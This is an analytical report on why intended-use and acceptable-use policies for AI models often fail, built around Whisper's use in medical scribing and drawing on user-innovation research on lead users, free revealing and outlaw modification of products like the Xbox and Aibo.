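# Downstream users repurposing AI models and the limits of intended-use safety policies

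## What intended-use policies are and what they must do to work

An intended-use policy is any safety measure that depends on a statement of what an AI model is for, or of what people may not use it for. Developers publish these statements with their models as descriptions, contract terms or licence conditions. The people who receive a model often want to use it for something else. Repurposing means putting a model to a use its developer did not plan or has excluded, with or without changing the model. Users of ordinary products do much the same, and Eric von Hippel and other researchers on user innovation have measured for decades how often. Relying on an intended-use policy in effect means assuming that AI users will behave differently, or that somebody can make them do so.

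One well-documented case is Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI put online for anyone to download. In the model card, the document that accompanies and describes a model, OpenAI named AI researchers as the primary intended users but acknowledged that developers might want Whisper for transcription. The company recommended against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and warned that transcripts may contain text nobody spoke, an error called hallucination.

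Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that by October 2024 over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had adopted a Whisper-based tool from Nabla to write up consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Computer scientists had found 187 hallucinations in just over 13,000 clear audio snippets, a rate of about 1.4 percent. Two of the researchers, Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane, judged nearly 40 percent of the hallucinations harmful or concerning. One transcript included a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

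OpenAI is the developer, the organisation that trains a model and releases it. Nabla is a deployer because it built a released model into a product, and so is a clinic that builds Nabla's tool into its own routine. "Downstream user" covers anyone who receives a model after release: deployers, people who modify the model, and end users such as the doctor who reads the note. Nabla also made a derivative model, which is a model made from another by further training, merging or compression. Nabla (2024) put the effort at three years and $5 million, with 7,000 hours of recorded medical encounters as training data. Nabla's *How we built the best speech to text engine for medical encounters* describes early training runs that took only a day and a half.

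A developer's statement about its model may not apply to a derivative. OpenAI wrote its warning about Whisper, not about the model Nabla built from it. Nabla (2024) made this point in a second post two days after its first, reporting that its own model had not hallucinated on any of the 187 samples. But these were the samples on which Whisper had failed, so almost any other model would probably do better on them, and the test doesn't show how often Nabla's model fails on recordings that Whisper handles well. Medical scribes in general still make errors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) covers an audit in which Ontario's auditor general found that scribes recommended by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information.

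### Which statements bind anyone

Model cards are not enforceable contracts, as Klyman (2024) pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, and developers seldom refer to them in their licences or terms of service. A card's list of out-of-scope uses, including Whisper's, is therefore advice. The code and weights in OpenAI's *Whisper* repository are available under the MIT License, while the card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Both are permissive software licences with no list of forbidden uses, so a company that builds a medical product on the weights goes against a recommendation but does not breach either licence.

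An acceptable use policy lists the uses a developer prohibits or restricts. It is a stronger instrument because the developer makes it binding by writing it into terms of service or a licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's services, including the end users of products that other firms build on its Claude models, even though some of these users will never have seen the policy.

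Developers of downloadable models usually set use restrictions through a behavioural-use licence, which lets people copy and change the model but forbids listed uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same bans. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 language model forbids a long list of uses, and Klyman noted that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried that licence. The legal force of these licences is uncertain because they rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers trained models at all. It is also unclear whether the clauses still bind users after a model has been passed on several times.

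Developers also sign private contracts with cloud companies and large customers, and these may loosen or tighten the public list without outsiders knowing. Legislators define intended purpose in statutes too, which bind the parties they name regardless of what the model card contains.

Klyman's survey covers the acceptable use policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, including 12 that released the weights of their flagship models. He coded the policies line by line into 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of these, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had 6. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, 21 explicitly banned child sexual abuse material and other harm to children, and only 8 restricted medical advice. These counts do not measure strictness, because Klyman credited a policy with a restriction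 only where the wording nearly matched that category, so one broad ban could count for less than several narrow ones. All 30 policies also had a catch-all ban on illegal content. Still, a deployer offering models from several developers would have had to enforce several quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that deployers tried to do so.

Klyman found little information about what developers did when someone broke the rules. In a blog post that preceded the paper of the same name, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, he reported that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and 2 gave users a justification for enforcement. In a later round of transparency reports, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some high-level details about enforcement and 7 disclosed whether they gave justifications. The two rounds covered different groups of developers,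 so this is only loosely a trend. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI.

### Three jobs for one statement

Developers use statements of intended use to limit what a risk assessment covers, to restrain users, and to assign blame afterwards. A statement that does one of these well can still fail completely at another.

No developer can test a general-purpose model for every use, so a statement of intended use shows which uses the developer has tested. OpenAI put its cautions about Whisper under the heading "Evaluated Use". It had mainly evaluated speech recognition and translation into English, and it urged others to run robust evaluations in their own domain before deploying the model. Microsoft similarly placed production use of its language model Phi-2 without evaluation outside the scope of the project. This documentation is honest,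 but it becomes a safety problem when nobody downstream does the remaining testing, or when the developer assumes that an untested use will not happen.

An intended-use policy meant to restrain people, rather than only document a model's intended use, has to change what someone does. Such policies usually ban certain uses and threaten a penalty. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists forbidden uses and warns that people who break the rules may lose access.

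Companies can cite intended-use policies in court to dispute blame for harm. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, sued the company for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm at least in part to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". TechSpot reported that the company also relied on terms that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

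That defence is somewhat strained. A company can hardly ban a use it has not thought of, so the ban is evidence that the use was foreseeable. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because lawyers often plead alternative arguments. OpenAI relied more directly on a lack of foresight in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's request that a federal court dismiss the suit on the ground that the company could not have known what the shooter planned.

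Klyman had argued before either case that acceptable use policies shift responsibility from developers to users, who are often the wrong people to bear it. He gave the example of a vulnerable person who asks a model for help with self-harm, as opposed to someone who deliberately spreads self-harm material. Under the Llama licences, users even agree to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use. A ban can shift responsibility without restraining anyone, so developers have a reason to write bans they cannot enforce. In Klyman's survey, developers that released model weights listed an average of 24.5 bans, compared with 20 for those that did not. He offered several explanations, including that developers lose little by adding a ban that nobody can enforce against individual users.

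### Four conditions for restraint

An intended-use policy can restrain a user who would rather ignore it only if the developer foresees the use, the rule reaches the user, someone detects the breach, and a sanction follows. Whisper's policy fell short on all four conditions, to different degrees.

In the card, OpenAI anticipated surveillance, accessibility tools and the classification of people by their voices, but it did not mention medicine. It is unclear whether a consultation note is a "decision-making context", because the doctor makes the decisions but later treatment may depend on the note. With wording this general, the deployer decides whether the warning covers its product, and could conclude in good faith that it does not.

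The warning reached Nabla, which called Whisper's limitations well documented and gave them as its reason for retraining the model. Other deployers saw a weaker version. In its catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, Microsoft advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI had recommended against such use. NVIDIA describes its optimised version as ready for commercial use and links to OpenAI's model card for other details. A doctor using the finished product deals with Nabla and has no particular reason to read either page.

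Journalists had to detect the problem because OpenAI cannot see what runs on the machines of people who download Whisper. People downloaded one recent version over 4.2 million times in a single month. Checking for errors was also hard inside the clinic, because Nabla's tool erased the original audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla replied that storing every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, that clinicians could opt in to storage with the patient's consent, and that the doctor who saw the patient reviewed each note while the visit was still fresh.

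OpenAI could not impose sanctions, because the licence contained no ban and nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

Any one of these gaps would have been enough to make the policy fail. If OpenAI had banned clinical use in the licence and been ready to sue, it would still have learned nothing about a product running on someone else's servers. If it had known about every clinic but had only the MIT License, it would have had no term to enforce. A strictly enforced ban on "surveillance" would not have covered medical scribes, and a ban that a reseller left out of its own catalogue would not have reached the reseller's customers. The weaknesses also compound. If each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two cases out of five.

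Klyman gives a reason to think this standard is too demanding: most users are not bad actors, and companies tend to obey terms because their lawyers dislike risk. If a user is willing to comply, it is enough that the developer foresaw the use and that the rule reached the user. Nabla's case complicates both positions. The company read OpenAI's warning and brought the model into hospitals anyway. But it also spent heavily on fixing the defect OpenAI had described and had professional medical scribes evaluate each new version, which is close to what the model card recommended. The warning seems to have influenced how Nabla used the model, but it did not keep the model out of medicine.

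### Hosted and open-weight release

How a developer releases a model determines which of the four conditions the developer can still influence. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

OpenAI offered Whisper both through its API and as an open model, and applied different rules to each. Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, quoted a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its API, while the model card for the open version only recommends against them. Hint Health, a clinical technology vendor, had added the hosted version to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe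 consultations. Its purpose was much like Nabla's, but here OpenAI had a contract with an account holder and could close the account.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The use is foreseen | The developer can observe new uses and revise its list | The developer has to guess before release, and later bans generally come too late for copies already downloaded |
| The rule reaches the user | The account holder accepts the terms, though that firm's own customers may not see them | The card or licence sits beside the weights, and later copies may lack it |
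| A breach is detected | The developer or host can screen requests and keep logs | The developer sees nothing that happens on the user's machines |
| A sanction follows | The developer can warn, slow, suspend or close an account | The developer can at most sue, and only if the licence contains the ban |

A developer that hosts its model can enforce a usage policy, but it chooses how much to do so. OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications before launch. According to its usage policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. It has since reintroduced approval for a few categories, such as national security work and services that resell direct access to its models.

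The content of the rules has also changed. Under the policies that took effect on November 20, 2026, OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before anyone relies on it, but exempts summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. A hosted scribe whose notes a doctor reads and approves would probably satisfy both companies. Requiring review is more realistic than a blanket warning about high-risk domains, but it is harder to check, because a developer's logs can show that a clinic sent audio and received a transcript but not whether the doctor read it.

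## Why users change products, and which users do it

A developer writing an intended-use policy must guess what people will do with a model before they have it. Manufacturers of other products face the same problem when customers rework what they buy. Researchers call it user innovation when someone develops or modifies a product because they expect to benefit from using it, not from selling it. Whether a firm counts as a user depends on the product. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) gives the example of Boeing, which manufactures aircraft but uses machine tools. If Boeing improves the metal-forming machinery in its own factory, that is a user innovation.

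This sense of "user" is narrower than "downstream user". A clinic that adapts a speech model to write up its own consultations is a user innovator. Nabla, which sells its medical scribe to clinics, is a manufacturer that builds on someone else's component. The research therefore applies more directly to people and organisations that adapt a model for their own use than to start-ups that adapt one for sale.

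Rates of user innovation also include many changes that depart from a product's design but stay close to its purpose. One mountain biker in a survey, for example, had drilled metal studs into his tyres so that he could ride on ice. These rates therefore don't measure how often people repurpose products.

### Benefits, costs and sticky information

People need different things, but manufacturers look for groups of customers similar enough to buy the same product. Von Hippel cites a review of 15 market-segmentation studies that divided customers into an average of 5.5 segments, with 46 percent of the variation in needs remaining within the segments. Because a manufacturer has to spread its development costs over many buyers, it designs for what a segment has in common, which leaves many customers slightly dissatisfied and some seriously so.

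Von Hippel and Carliss Baldwin built a small model of why a dissatisfied customer often can't pay a specialist to make exactly the right product. Suppose a solution costs C to develop, whether a user or a manufacturer does the work. No user will then pay a manufacturer more than C. The manufacturer also has a fixed cost T for dealing with customers at all, such as drawing up a general contract, and a further cost t for each customer. If N users want the solution, the manufacturer breaks even only when N(C − t) is at least C + T. If T is ten times C and t is a quarter of C, the manufacturer needs at least 15 customers. If only two to fourteen users have the same problem, each must solve it separately unless they share their work. A user with a unique problem always does better to solve it in house.

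The model favours manufacturers because it assumes that they know as much about the problem as the user does. In practice, much of this knowledge is sticky information, meaning that it is hard to transfer from the person who holds it. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied a computer manufacturer that had ordered a camera-guided robot arm to place chips on circuit boards. The arm worked in its developers' laboratory but failed in the factory whenever a board was light yellow, because the camera could not distinguish the metal patterns from that background. Factory staff knew that the boards varied in colour but had not mentioned it because they did not know that it mattered, and the sample boards they had supplied happened to be green.

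The circuit board's colour became relevant only when the developers chose a vision system. Neither they nor the users could have said in advance which of the board's many properties would cause trouble. Predicting uses is difficult for the same reason. A developer can ask customers what they intend to do, but customers may not know which facts about their work are worth reporting, and they will think of some uses only after trying the product.

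Sticky information also affects the kinds of innovation users and manufacturers produce. In a study of two types of scientific instrument, William Riggs and von Hippel found that users had made 82 percent of the improvements that let an instrument do something new, while manufacturers had made 87 percent of those that improved convenience or reliability. The study covered only 64 improvements and did not control for how profitable each kind was. But if the pattern is general, users are most likely to make the changes that manufacturers are least able to predict.

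Users can often innovate very cheaply because they already have the knowledge and the tools. Sarah Slaughter studied builders who worked with stressed-skin panels, sandwiches of plywood and foam used as house walls. One builder had to run wires to switches in the middle of the panels without weakening them, so he fixed an electrically heated wire to the end of a pole and melted a channel through the foam. It took him an hour and cost $40. Builders made 82 percent of the 34 innovations Slaughter traced, at an average cost of $153. She estimated that just waiting for a manufacturer to deliver a solution would have cost them over $12,000 on average.

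The law can widen or narrow this gap. In the United States, a manufacturer implicitly warrants that its product is fit for its intended use, while a user who builds a product for itself generally bears only its own losses if it fails. But users whose work affects other people do worry about liability. Christian Lüthje found that surgeons at German university clinics who were more concerned about legal problems were significantly less likely to develop their own equipment. The finding is correlational, but it suggests that a credible threat of legal consequences can deter some professional users.

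Users innovate when they expect the benefit to outweigh the money, time and effort required. The benefit need not be practical. When Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf asked 684 open-source programmers for their three main reasons for writing code, 58 percent said they needed the code and 45 percent named intellectual stimulation. Counting enjoyment as a benefit makes the rule hard to refute, because one can always explain an unexpected innovation by supposing that the innovator enjoyed it. The rule is more useful for predicting that more people will innovate if innovation becomes easier or less expensive and nothing else changes.

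### A worked example

When the cost of changing a product falls, the number of additional users who change it depends on how benefits vary across users. As an invented example, suppose a product has a million users who would each gain something from one particular change, and their benefits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $200, so that small benefits are common and large ones increasingly rare. The share of users whose benefit exceeds a cost of c dollars is e^(−c/200). If the change costs $2,000, this share is e^(−10), or about 45 people. If it costs $200, the share is e^(−1), or about 368,000 people. Cutting the cost to a tenth therefore increases the number of innovators about 8,000-fold.

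At the higher cost, a maker that studied its typical customer would see no reason to expect innovation, which would be correct for 999,955 customers but wrong for the few who would innovate.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed distribution, as two alternatives with the same mean illustrate.

| Distribution of benefits (mean $200) | Innovators if the cost is $2,000 | Innovators if the cost is $200 |
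|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 368,000 |
| Spread evenly between $0 and $400 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, minimum $100, exponent 2) | 2,500 | 250,000 |

In all three cases, more people innovate as the cost falls, but the number who innovate at $2,000 ranges from zero to 2,500, depending entirely on how many users have unusually strong needs. The calculation also uses the same cost for everyone. If the people with the strongest needs also tend to have the best skills, their costs will be lower, and more of them will innovate while the cost to everyone else is still high.

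### How many users innovate

Von Hippel collected eight surveys that asked people whether they had developed or modified a particular kind of product for their own use.

| Product | Respondents | Share who had innovated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board design software | 136 user firms | 24.3% |
| Pipe-hanger hardware | Employees of 74 installation firms | 36% |
| Library information systems | 102 Australian libraries | 26% |
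| Surgical equipment | 261 surgeons at German university clinics | 22% |
| Security features of Apache web server software | 131 technically sophisticated webmasters | 19.1% |
| Outdoor consumer products | 153 recipients of mail-order catalogues | 9.8% |
| "Extreme" sports equipment | 197 members of four specialised groups | 37.8% |
| Mountain-bike equipment | 291 riders in one region | 19.2% |

The 37.8 percent for extreme sports is probably a mistake. Later in the same chapter, von Hippel gives 37.8 percent as that survey's response rate and says 32 percent of respondents had innovated. *User Innovation and Hacking* (von Hippel and Paradiso, 2008) repeats the higher figure. Without that figure, the range is 9.8 to 36 percent.

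Von Hippel warns against treating any of these figures as the rate for a whole population. People who have innovated are more likely to answer a questionnaire about innovation, and most of the surveys reached people who cared a great deal about the product, such as surgeons and serious mountain bikers. The catalogue recipients were the closest to ordinary consumers, and they had the lowest rate even though they were asked about any outdoor product they owned.

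If nobody who ignored the questionnaire had innovated, the innovation rate would fall from 32 to about 12 percent for extreme sports and from 22 to about 7 percent for surgeons. That is an extreme assumption, so the true rates for these groups are probably higher, although self-reporting could still inflate respondents' answers. All eight surveys also had at least one author who has published with von Hippel, so more replications by other researchers would help.

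National surveys sample the whole population, which avoids over-representing keen users, and their rates are much lower. *The User Innovation Paradigm* (Gambardella, Raasch and von Hippel, 2017) collects results showing that 6.1 percent of adults in the United Kingdom, 5.2 percent in the United States and 3.7 percent in Japan had developed or modified a consumer product for themselves. Because respondents could count any consumer product, the rate for a typical single product must be lower still.

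These are still large numbers of people. Gambardella and colleagues estimate 2.9 million in Britain and 16 million in the United States, although their figures for total and average US spending imply closer to 12 million. British consumers spent an estimated $5.2 billion a year on such projects, including the value of their time, while companies spent $3.6 billion on research and development for consumer products.

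The eight surveys set no minimum for technical or commercial importance, and von Hippel agrees that most of the changes were probably minor. He still counts them as innovations, arguing that most innovations by manufacturers are minor too and that small improvements add up. In rayon manufacture, for example, they accounted for about 80 percent of the reductions in unit cost. This is a reasonable defence of the economic importance of user innovation, but commercial importance hardly matters for an intended-use policy, because a trivial change may be enough to put a product to a forbidden use.

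Surveys of modified equipment also miss new techniques that users invent with unmodified equipment. Surgeons perform many new operations with ordinary scalpels, for example, and snowboarders invent tricks on standard boards. The nearest equivalent in AI is finding a new use for a model without changing it, so survey rates could understate repurposing even if they overstate serious product development.

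### Lead users

Some users innovate more than others. Lead users have a need before most of the market does and expect to benefit greatly from solving it. Because their need comes early, other people are likely to want the same thing later. The expected benefit gives lead users a reason to act now instead of waiting for a manufacturer.

Urban and von Hippel (1988) ran the first empirical test, reported in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*. They studied software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect chips in electronic products. Expert engineers told them that manufacturers were packing components more and more densely, so they chose density as the trend on which a lead user would be ahead. In 1985 they contacted about 178 people who used, supervised or supported such software, and 136 completed the questionnaire.

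Some survey questions measured the density of a firm's circuit boards: how many layers they had, how narrow the wiring was, and whether the firm soldered components directly to the surface. Others were meant to show how much the firm would gain from better software: how satisfied it was with commercial systems, how early it had started using them, how innovative it considered itself, and whether it had built its own. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, to identify a lead-user group of 38 and a second group of 98. In the lead-user group, 87 percent had built their own system, compared with 1 percent of the others.

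This contrast is partly a result of the method, which used whether a respondent had built a system as one of the answers for forming the groups. That answer distinguished the groups far better than any other. The finding that lead users innovate is therefore less surprising than the percentages suggest. The more informative result is that the builders also tended to be ahead on the trend. The lead users' boards had an average of 7.1 layers, against 4.0 for the other group, and they had adopted design software about seven years earlier. The two groups explained only 24 percent of the variation in the answers, so answers still varied considerably within each group.

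In the survey, 23 percent of the responding firms had developed their own software, and one had spent more than 25 person-years on it over two years. The suppliers had said beforehand that few customers would do this because it was too expensive and demanded too much expertise.

Urban and von Hippel next asked whether ordinary users would want what lead users had made. Experts from five lead-user firms specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of the firms already used. A sample of users then compared a description of this system with their own system, the best commercial product and a specialised design for curved boards. The lead users' system was the first choice of 78.6 percent, while 4.9 percent chose the best commercial product. Respondents preferred the lead users' system to the best commercial product even at twice that product's price. Among the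 respondents the researchers could classify, 92 percent of the 17 lead users and about 80 percent of the 43 others put it first.

These people were judging a description rather than buying a product, and the researchers did not test whether ordinary users would have designed something equally attractive. It was also a single case, though 3M later tried the method on a larger scale. Still, the other users' preferences suggest that a maker could learn something about how ordinary customers will later use its product by looking at what its most demanding customers have already built.

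Pamela Morrison, John Roberts and von Hippel found a similar pattern, using a different measure, when they surveyed Australian libraries about their computerised catalogues. Twenty-six percent had modified their catalogues far beyond the adjustments that manufacturers allowed for. These libraries were more likely to be ahead of the field, to have in-house technical skills, to have an incentive to make changes, and to have trouble finding an outside firm to do the work. A statistical model with these four factors correctly classified 88 percent of the libraries, a useful but not huge improvement on the 74 percent that would have been classified correctly by assuming that no library had made such changes.

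Few lead users make more than one important innovation, so a maker can't rely on watching a fixed group of inventors. In a *Democratizing Innovation* table of important innovations in scientific instruments, process equipment and sports equipment, 74 of the 78 users with clear records had made only one.

### How varied the changes are

The Australian libraries made 39 modifications, which served 25 different functions by a count of von Hippel's list. One library had books scattered over several buildings and added directions for finding them. Another added searches in several languages. Nine libraries independently built a web interface, but no other function had more than two builders. (Von Hippel's own text puts the overlap lower than his list does, with only 14 of the 39 resembling any other modification.)

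When the researchers showed these modifications to managers at two suppliers, the managers said their firms had generally known about the needs already, and that only 10 to 20 percent of the innovations had given them new information. Some of this may be hindsight, but a company could also plausibly know that libraries want better searches and wait until enough of them want the same one. A manufacturer may foresee a general need years in advance without knowing which customer will act on it or how.

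The Apache study tests more directly how well an expert can list users' needs. Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel compiled 45 security functions that users of this web server software might want, and had specialists correct the list. They then invited webmasters to add up to four needs of their own. Nearly half did, adding 92 needs after duplicates were removed, about twice the number on the original list. The researchers also measured how much users' needs differed, on a scale from 0 (everyone wants the same thing) to 1 (users do not cluster at all). The sample scored 0.98.

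Anyone may modify Apache, so the study also gave some evidence on the role of costs. Among users with the necessary skills, the 18 who had customised the software were more satisfied than the 44 who had not, but still not fully satisfied. The researchers estimated how much all the webmasters would pay to remove their remaining dissatisfactions, and compared this with the time the work would take. The benefit came to about $80 per day of programming, less than a programmer's wage, so further changes were not worth making. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the result depends on the researchers' decision to cut the stated willingness to pay by 80 percent to allow for exaggeration. Without that cut, the benefit would have been about $400 a day, which might well have paid for a programmer.

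### How changes spread

A change matters much more if others can copy it. Users often practise free revealing, which means giving others an innovation without charge. Von Hippel defines it strictly, as giving up all intellectual property rights and letting everyone have the information on equal terms. Open-source programmers nearly meet this definition, though they attach some licence conditions. The practice is much older than open-source software. In 1812 Richard Trevithick let anyone use his design for a high-pressure steam engine, and engineers at competing Cornish mines published their improvements in a monthly journal.

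Users have reason to give away their innovations because the alternatives, secrecy and patents, are often poor. Edwin Mansfield found in a study of 100 American firms that detailed information about a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. A patent typically costs thousands of dollars and can take years to obtain, which makes little sense for someone who has improved a bicycle. Innovators may also benefit from revealing their work, because other people find faults and suggest improvements, the innovator gains a reputation, and an open-source project that accepts a change will maintain it from then on.

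Many consumers who innovate are willing to share their designs, but few of their innovations spread. Gambardella and colleagues report that 44 percent of consumer innovators in Finland and 66 percent in Canada would share their designs with everyone for free, and many of the rest would share them selectively. In the national surveys, only 17 percent of British innovations had reached other users or companies, compared with about 6 percent in the United States and about 5 percent in Japan. Innovators who have solved their own problem may have little reason to write instructions or look for other people who would want the design.

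Low diffusion is a serious objection to the idea that user innovation transforms markets in general, but it is less of an obstacle with software. Gambardella and colleagues point out that a software design is virtually the product itself, whereas someone who wants to copy a physical invention has to build it. A place to share also helps. Libraries revealed 56 percent of their modifications, and those that kept theirs to themselves said that they had no convenient forum or that nobody else would be interested. Copying is routine where programmers have such places. Georg von Krogh and colleagues found that most of the code in the open-source projects they studied came from other projects and software libraries.

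Free revealing also lets many more people benefit from a change. Suppose, in the worked example, that 45 people each find it worth spending $2,000 on a change, and one of them publishes it so that anyone else can adopt it for $200. The change is then worthwhile for about 368,000 people, nearly all of whom would not have developed it themselves.

### Toolkits

Makers sometimes reduce the cost of innovation by supplying a toolkit, a set of design tools that lets users do the work that depends on knowing their own needs. Custom computer chips are the classic case. A customer used to describe what a chip should do, and the manufacturer designed it and built an expensive prototype. The customer then found faults, and the process started again. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway realised that every chip could have the same transistors, with only the connections between them varying. Manufacturers could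 keep the work that required knowledge of fabrication and let customers design the connections. By 2003, chips designed this way were worth more than $15 billion a year.

According to von Hippel, a good toolkit lets users test a design, see what went wrong and try again before anyone manufactures it. It works in a language they already know, so a circuit designer can use digital logic without learning how factories make chips. It also includes standard parts, so users need to design only what is new, and it produces designs that the factory can make without reworking them.

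A toolkit gives its maker some control because users can only create what the production system can make. Von Hippel calls this range the solution space. A pizza shop that lets customers choose the toppings but not the dough offers a small solution space. A chip manufacturer offers an enormous one because customers can connect the logic elements in any way they like, although they can still only design chips. The more general the building blocks are, the less the maker can predict what users will build.

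Makers also have commercial reasons not to support users who innovate. In the economic model by Gambardella and colleagues, supporting these users gives a firm useful ideas but also helps some customers do without its product. This support is profitable only when innovating users make up a large enough share of the market. The model also implies that firms will generally start supporting these users later than is best for society, because firms ignore part of the benefit to users.

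### Five predictions for AI models

None of these studies covered AI models, so the predictions below are inferences from other products. The predictions are about adaptation in general, including harmless changes and uses that a developer has excluded.

A minority of users will adapt models, but there will be a lot of them. At the rates in the national surveys, a million users would include between 37,000 and 61,000 innovators. Members of the public who use a model may resemble those samples, while people who run open-weight models are probably closer to the webmasters and surgeons. A general-purpose model also has many more possible uses than a pipe hanger, which should increase the number of users who adapt it. The prediction would be wrong if nearly everyone used models unchanged, or if only a handful of specialists adapted them.

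The first people to repurpose AI models will probably be lead users, who have a pressing need that existing products do not meet and the skills to adapt them. Their early adaptations should give developers some warning of what ordinary users will want later. But the definition of a lead user does not require good intentions, so a fraudster with an urgent need and a large expected profit fits it as well as a surgeon does. Some users will also continue after the developer objects.

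Developers will not be able to list the adaptations in detail in advance. The library managers' answers suggest that a developer can name many of the broad areas of use, such as medicine or law. The Apache study suggests that even a list written by experts will miss most of the specific needs within an area. A policy that names specific uses will therefore have gaps, while one that names broad categories will be as open to interpretation as Whisper's "high-risk domains".

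When users share these adaptations freely, some will spread far beyond the people who made them. Most probably won't spread, as in the national surveys. But users can copy a modified model or a set of instructions almost for free, so one capable person can supply very many people who could not have done the work themselves. If this is right, a policy that deters most potential innovators may still fail to prevent the use it prohibits.

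Finally, cheaper tools will raise the rate of adaptation, possibly very sharply. In 2008, von Hippel and Paradiso attributed users' growing ability to innovate to better computers and easier design tools. Unlike most toolkits, a language model lets users give instructions in everyday language and see the result at once. The worked example shows that a steady fall in cost could suddenly increase the number of innovators, but also that the size of the increase depends on the distribution of benefits, which nobody has measured for AI. A developer that saw little adaptation while the cost was high would have little basis for expecting it to remain rare once the cost fell.

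## When users adapt software and devices against the maker's wishes

Most research on user innovation covers people whose changes the manufacturer tolerates or welcomes. An intended-use policy must also account for people who carry on after the manufacturer has said no. Mollick (2004) called this parasitic innovation in *Innovations from the underground*, a master's thesis that von Hippel supervised. Mollick wrote that almost every complex proprietary system has a group of users trying to change or break it, whether because they want it to do more, out of curiosity, or occasionally out of anger.

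Flowers (2008) introduced the term "outlaw innovation" in *Harnessing the hackers*, and later researchers adopted it. In a 2006 conference version of the paper, Flowers defined outlaw users as people who "actively oppose or ignore the limitations imposed on them" by products, technical standards or laws. This definition includes both the few people who create a modification and the many who only use it. It doesn't require harm, so it covers someone who teaches a robot dog to dance as well as someone who breaks into computers to steal.

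Outlaw users can have the same skills and early needs as lead users, and may be the same people, but they often hide from the manufacturer because they may be breaking a warranty, a licence or the law. An AI developer may therefore never see what these users have made, which weakens the prediction that lead users will give developers some warning of later demand.

### How manufacturers respond

Flowers sorted companies' responses into five kinds. Many companies use several at once.

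| Response | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches outlaw users in order to fix flaws or copy ideas | Sony repaired the flaws that hackers had exploited in its PSP games console, and added a web browser after hackers had found a way to use one |
| Attack | Sues, threatens to sue, or lobbies for stricter laws | The music industry sued the file-sharing service Napster until it closed |
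| Adapt | Builds its own version of the innovation | Apple opened the iTunes music store, which sold over a billion downloads in less than three years |
| Influence | Supplies tools and an official place to share changes | The developers of the game Doom designed it so that players could modify it without damaging it |
| Absorb | Buys the innovation or hires the innovator | Valve bought Counter-Strike, a player-made modification of its game Half-Life, and hired the lead modifier |

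Sony responded in more than one way to a customer who wrote software for its robot dog, Aibo. In late 1999 the customer, known as AiboPet, began to publish programs that added new behaviours, including dancing to music, and let other owners reprogram their dogs. By October 2001 Sony had sent several letters asking AiboPet to remove files. AiboPet closed the disputed parts of the websites in protest, many owners took AiboPet's side, and Sony withdrew its objections. Sony released a development kit in 2002 and, two years later, a free set of tools very similar to AiboPet's, including one for creating dance routines.

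Legal action against a service can also lead to successors that are harder to stop. Napster kept a central record of which computers held which songs, so the courts could stop the service by acting against one company. Napster had 26.4 million users at its peak in February 2001 and shut down that July. Programmers had already released Gnutella, which lets people exchange files without a central server, and file sharing continued to grow.

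Sony controlled the PSP more subtly. Its updates removed the flaws that made the console hackable, and every new game required the latest update. Owners could refuse the updates, but then they had to give up new games.

In a later article, *Tapping Into the Underground* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Mollick argued that companies can do little to keep a determined community out of a product and should plan for breaches. He distinguished "elites", who innovate, from "kiddies", who use the elites' tools, and advised companies to support constructive elites while taking a harder line against destructive kiddies. Mollick and Flowers both studied products that already had an active underground, which excluded products whose locks held or that nobody cared to hack, so neither can say how often locking a product down fails.

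### The Xbox survey

Case studies also reveal little about what ordinary members of these communities want. Schulz and Wagner (2008), in *Outlaw Community Innovations*, surveyed people who had modified the first Xbox, a games console that Microsoft launched in 2001 at $299, less than the price of a similarly powerful personal computer. Console makers often accept a low price because they expect to earn money from games. A security mechanism prevented the Xbox from running software Microsoft had not authorised, but hackers had defeated it by the end of 2001.

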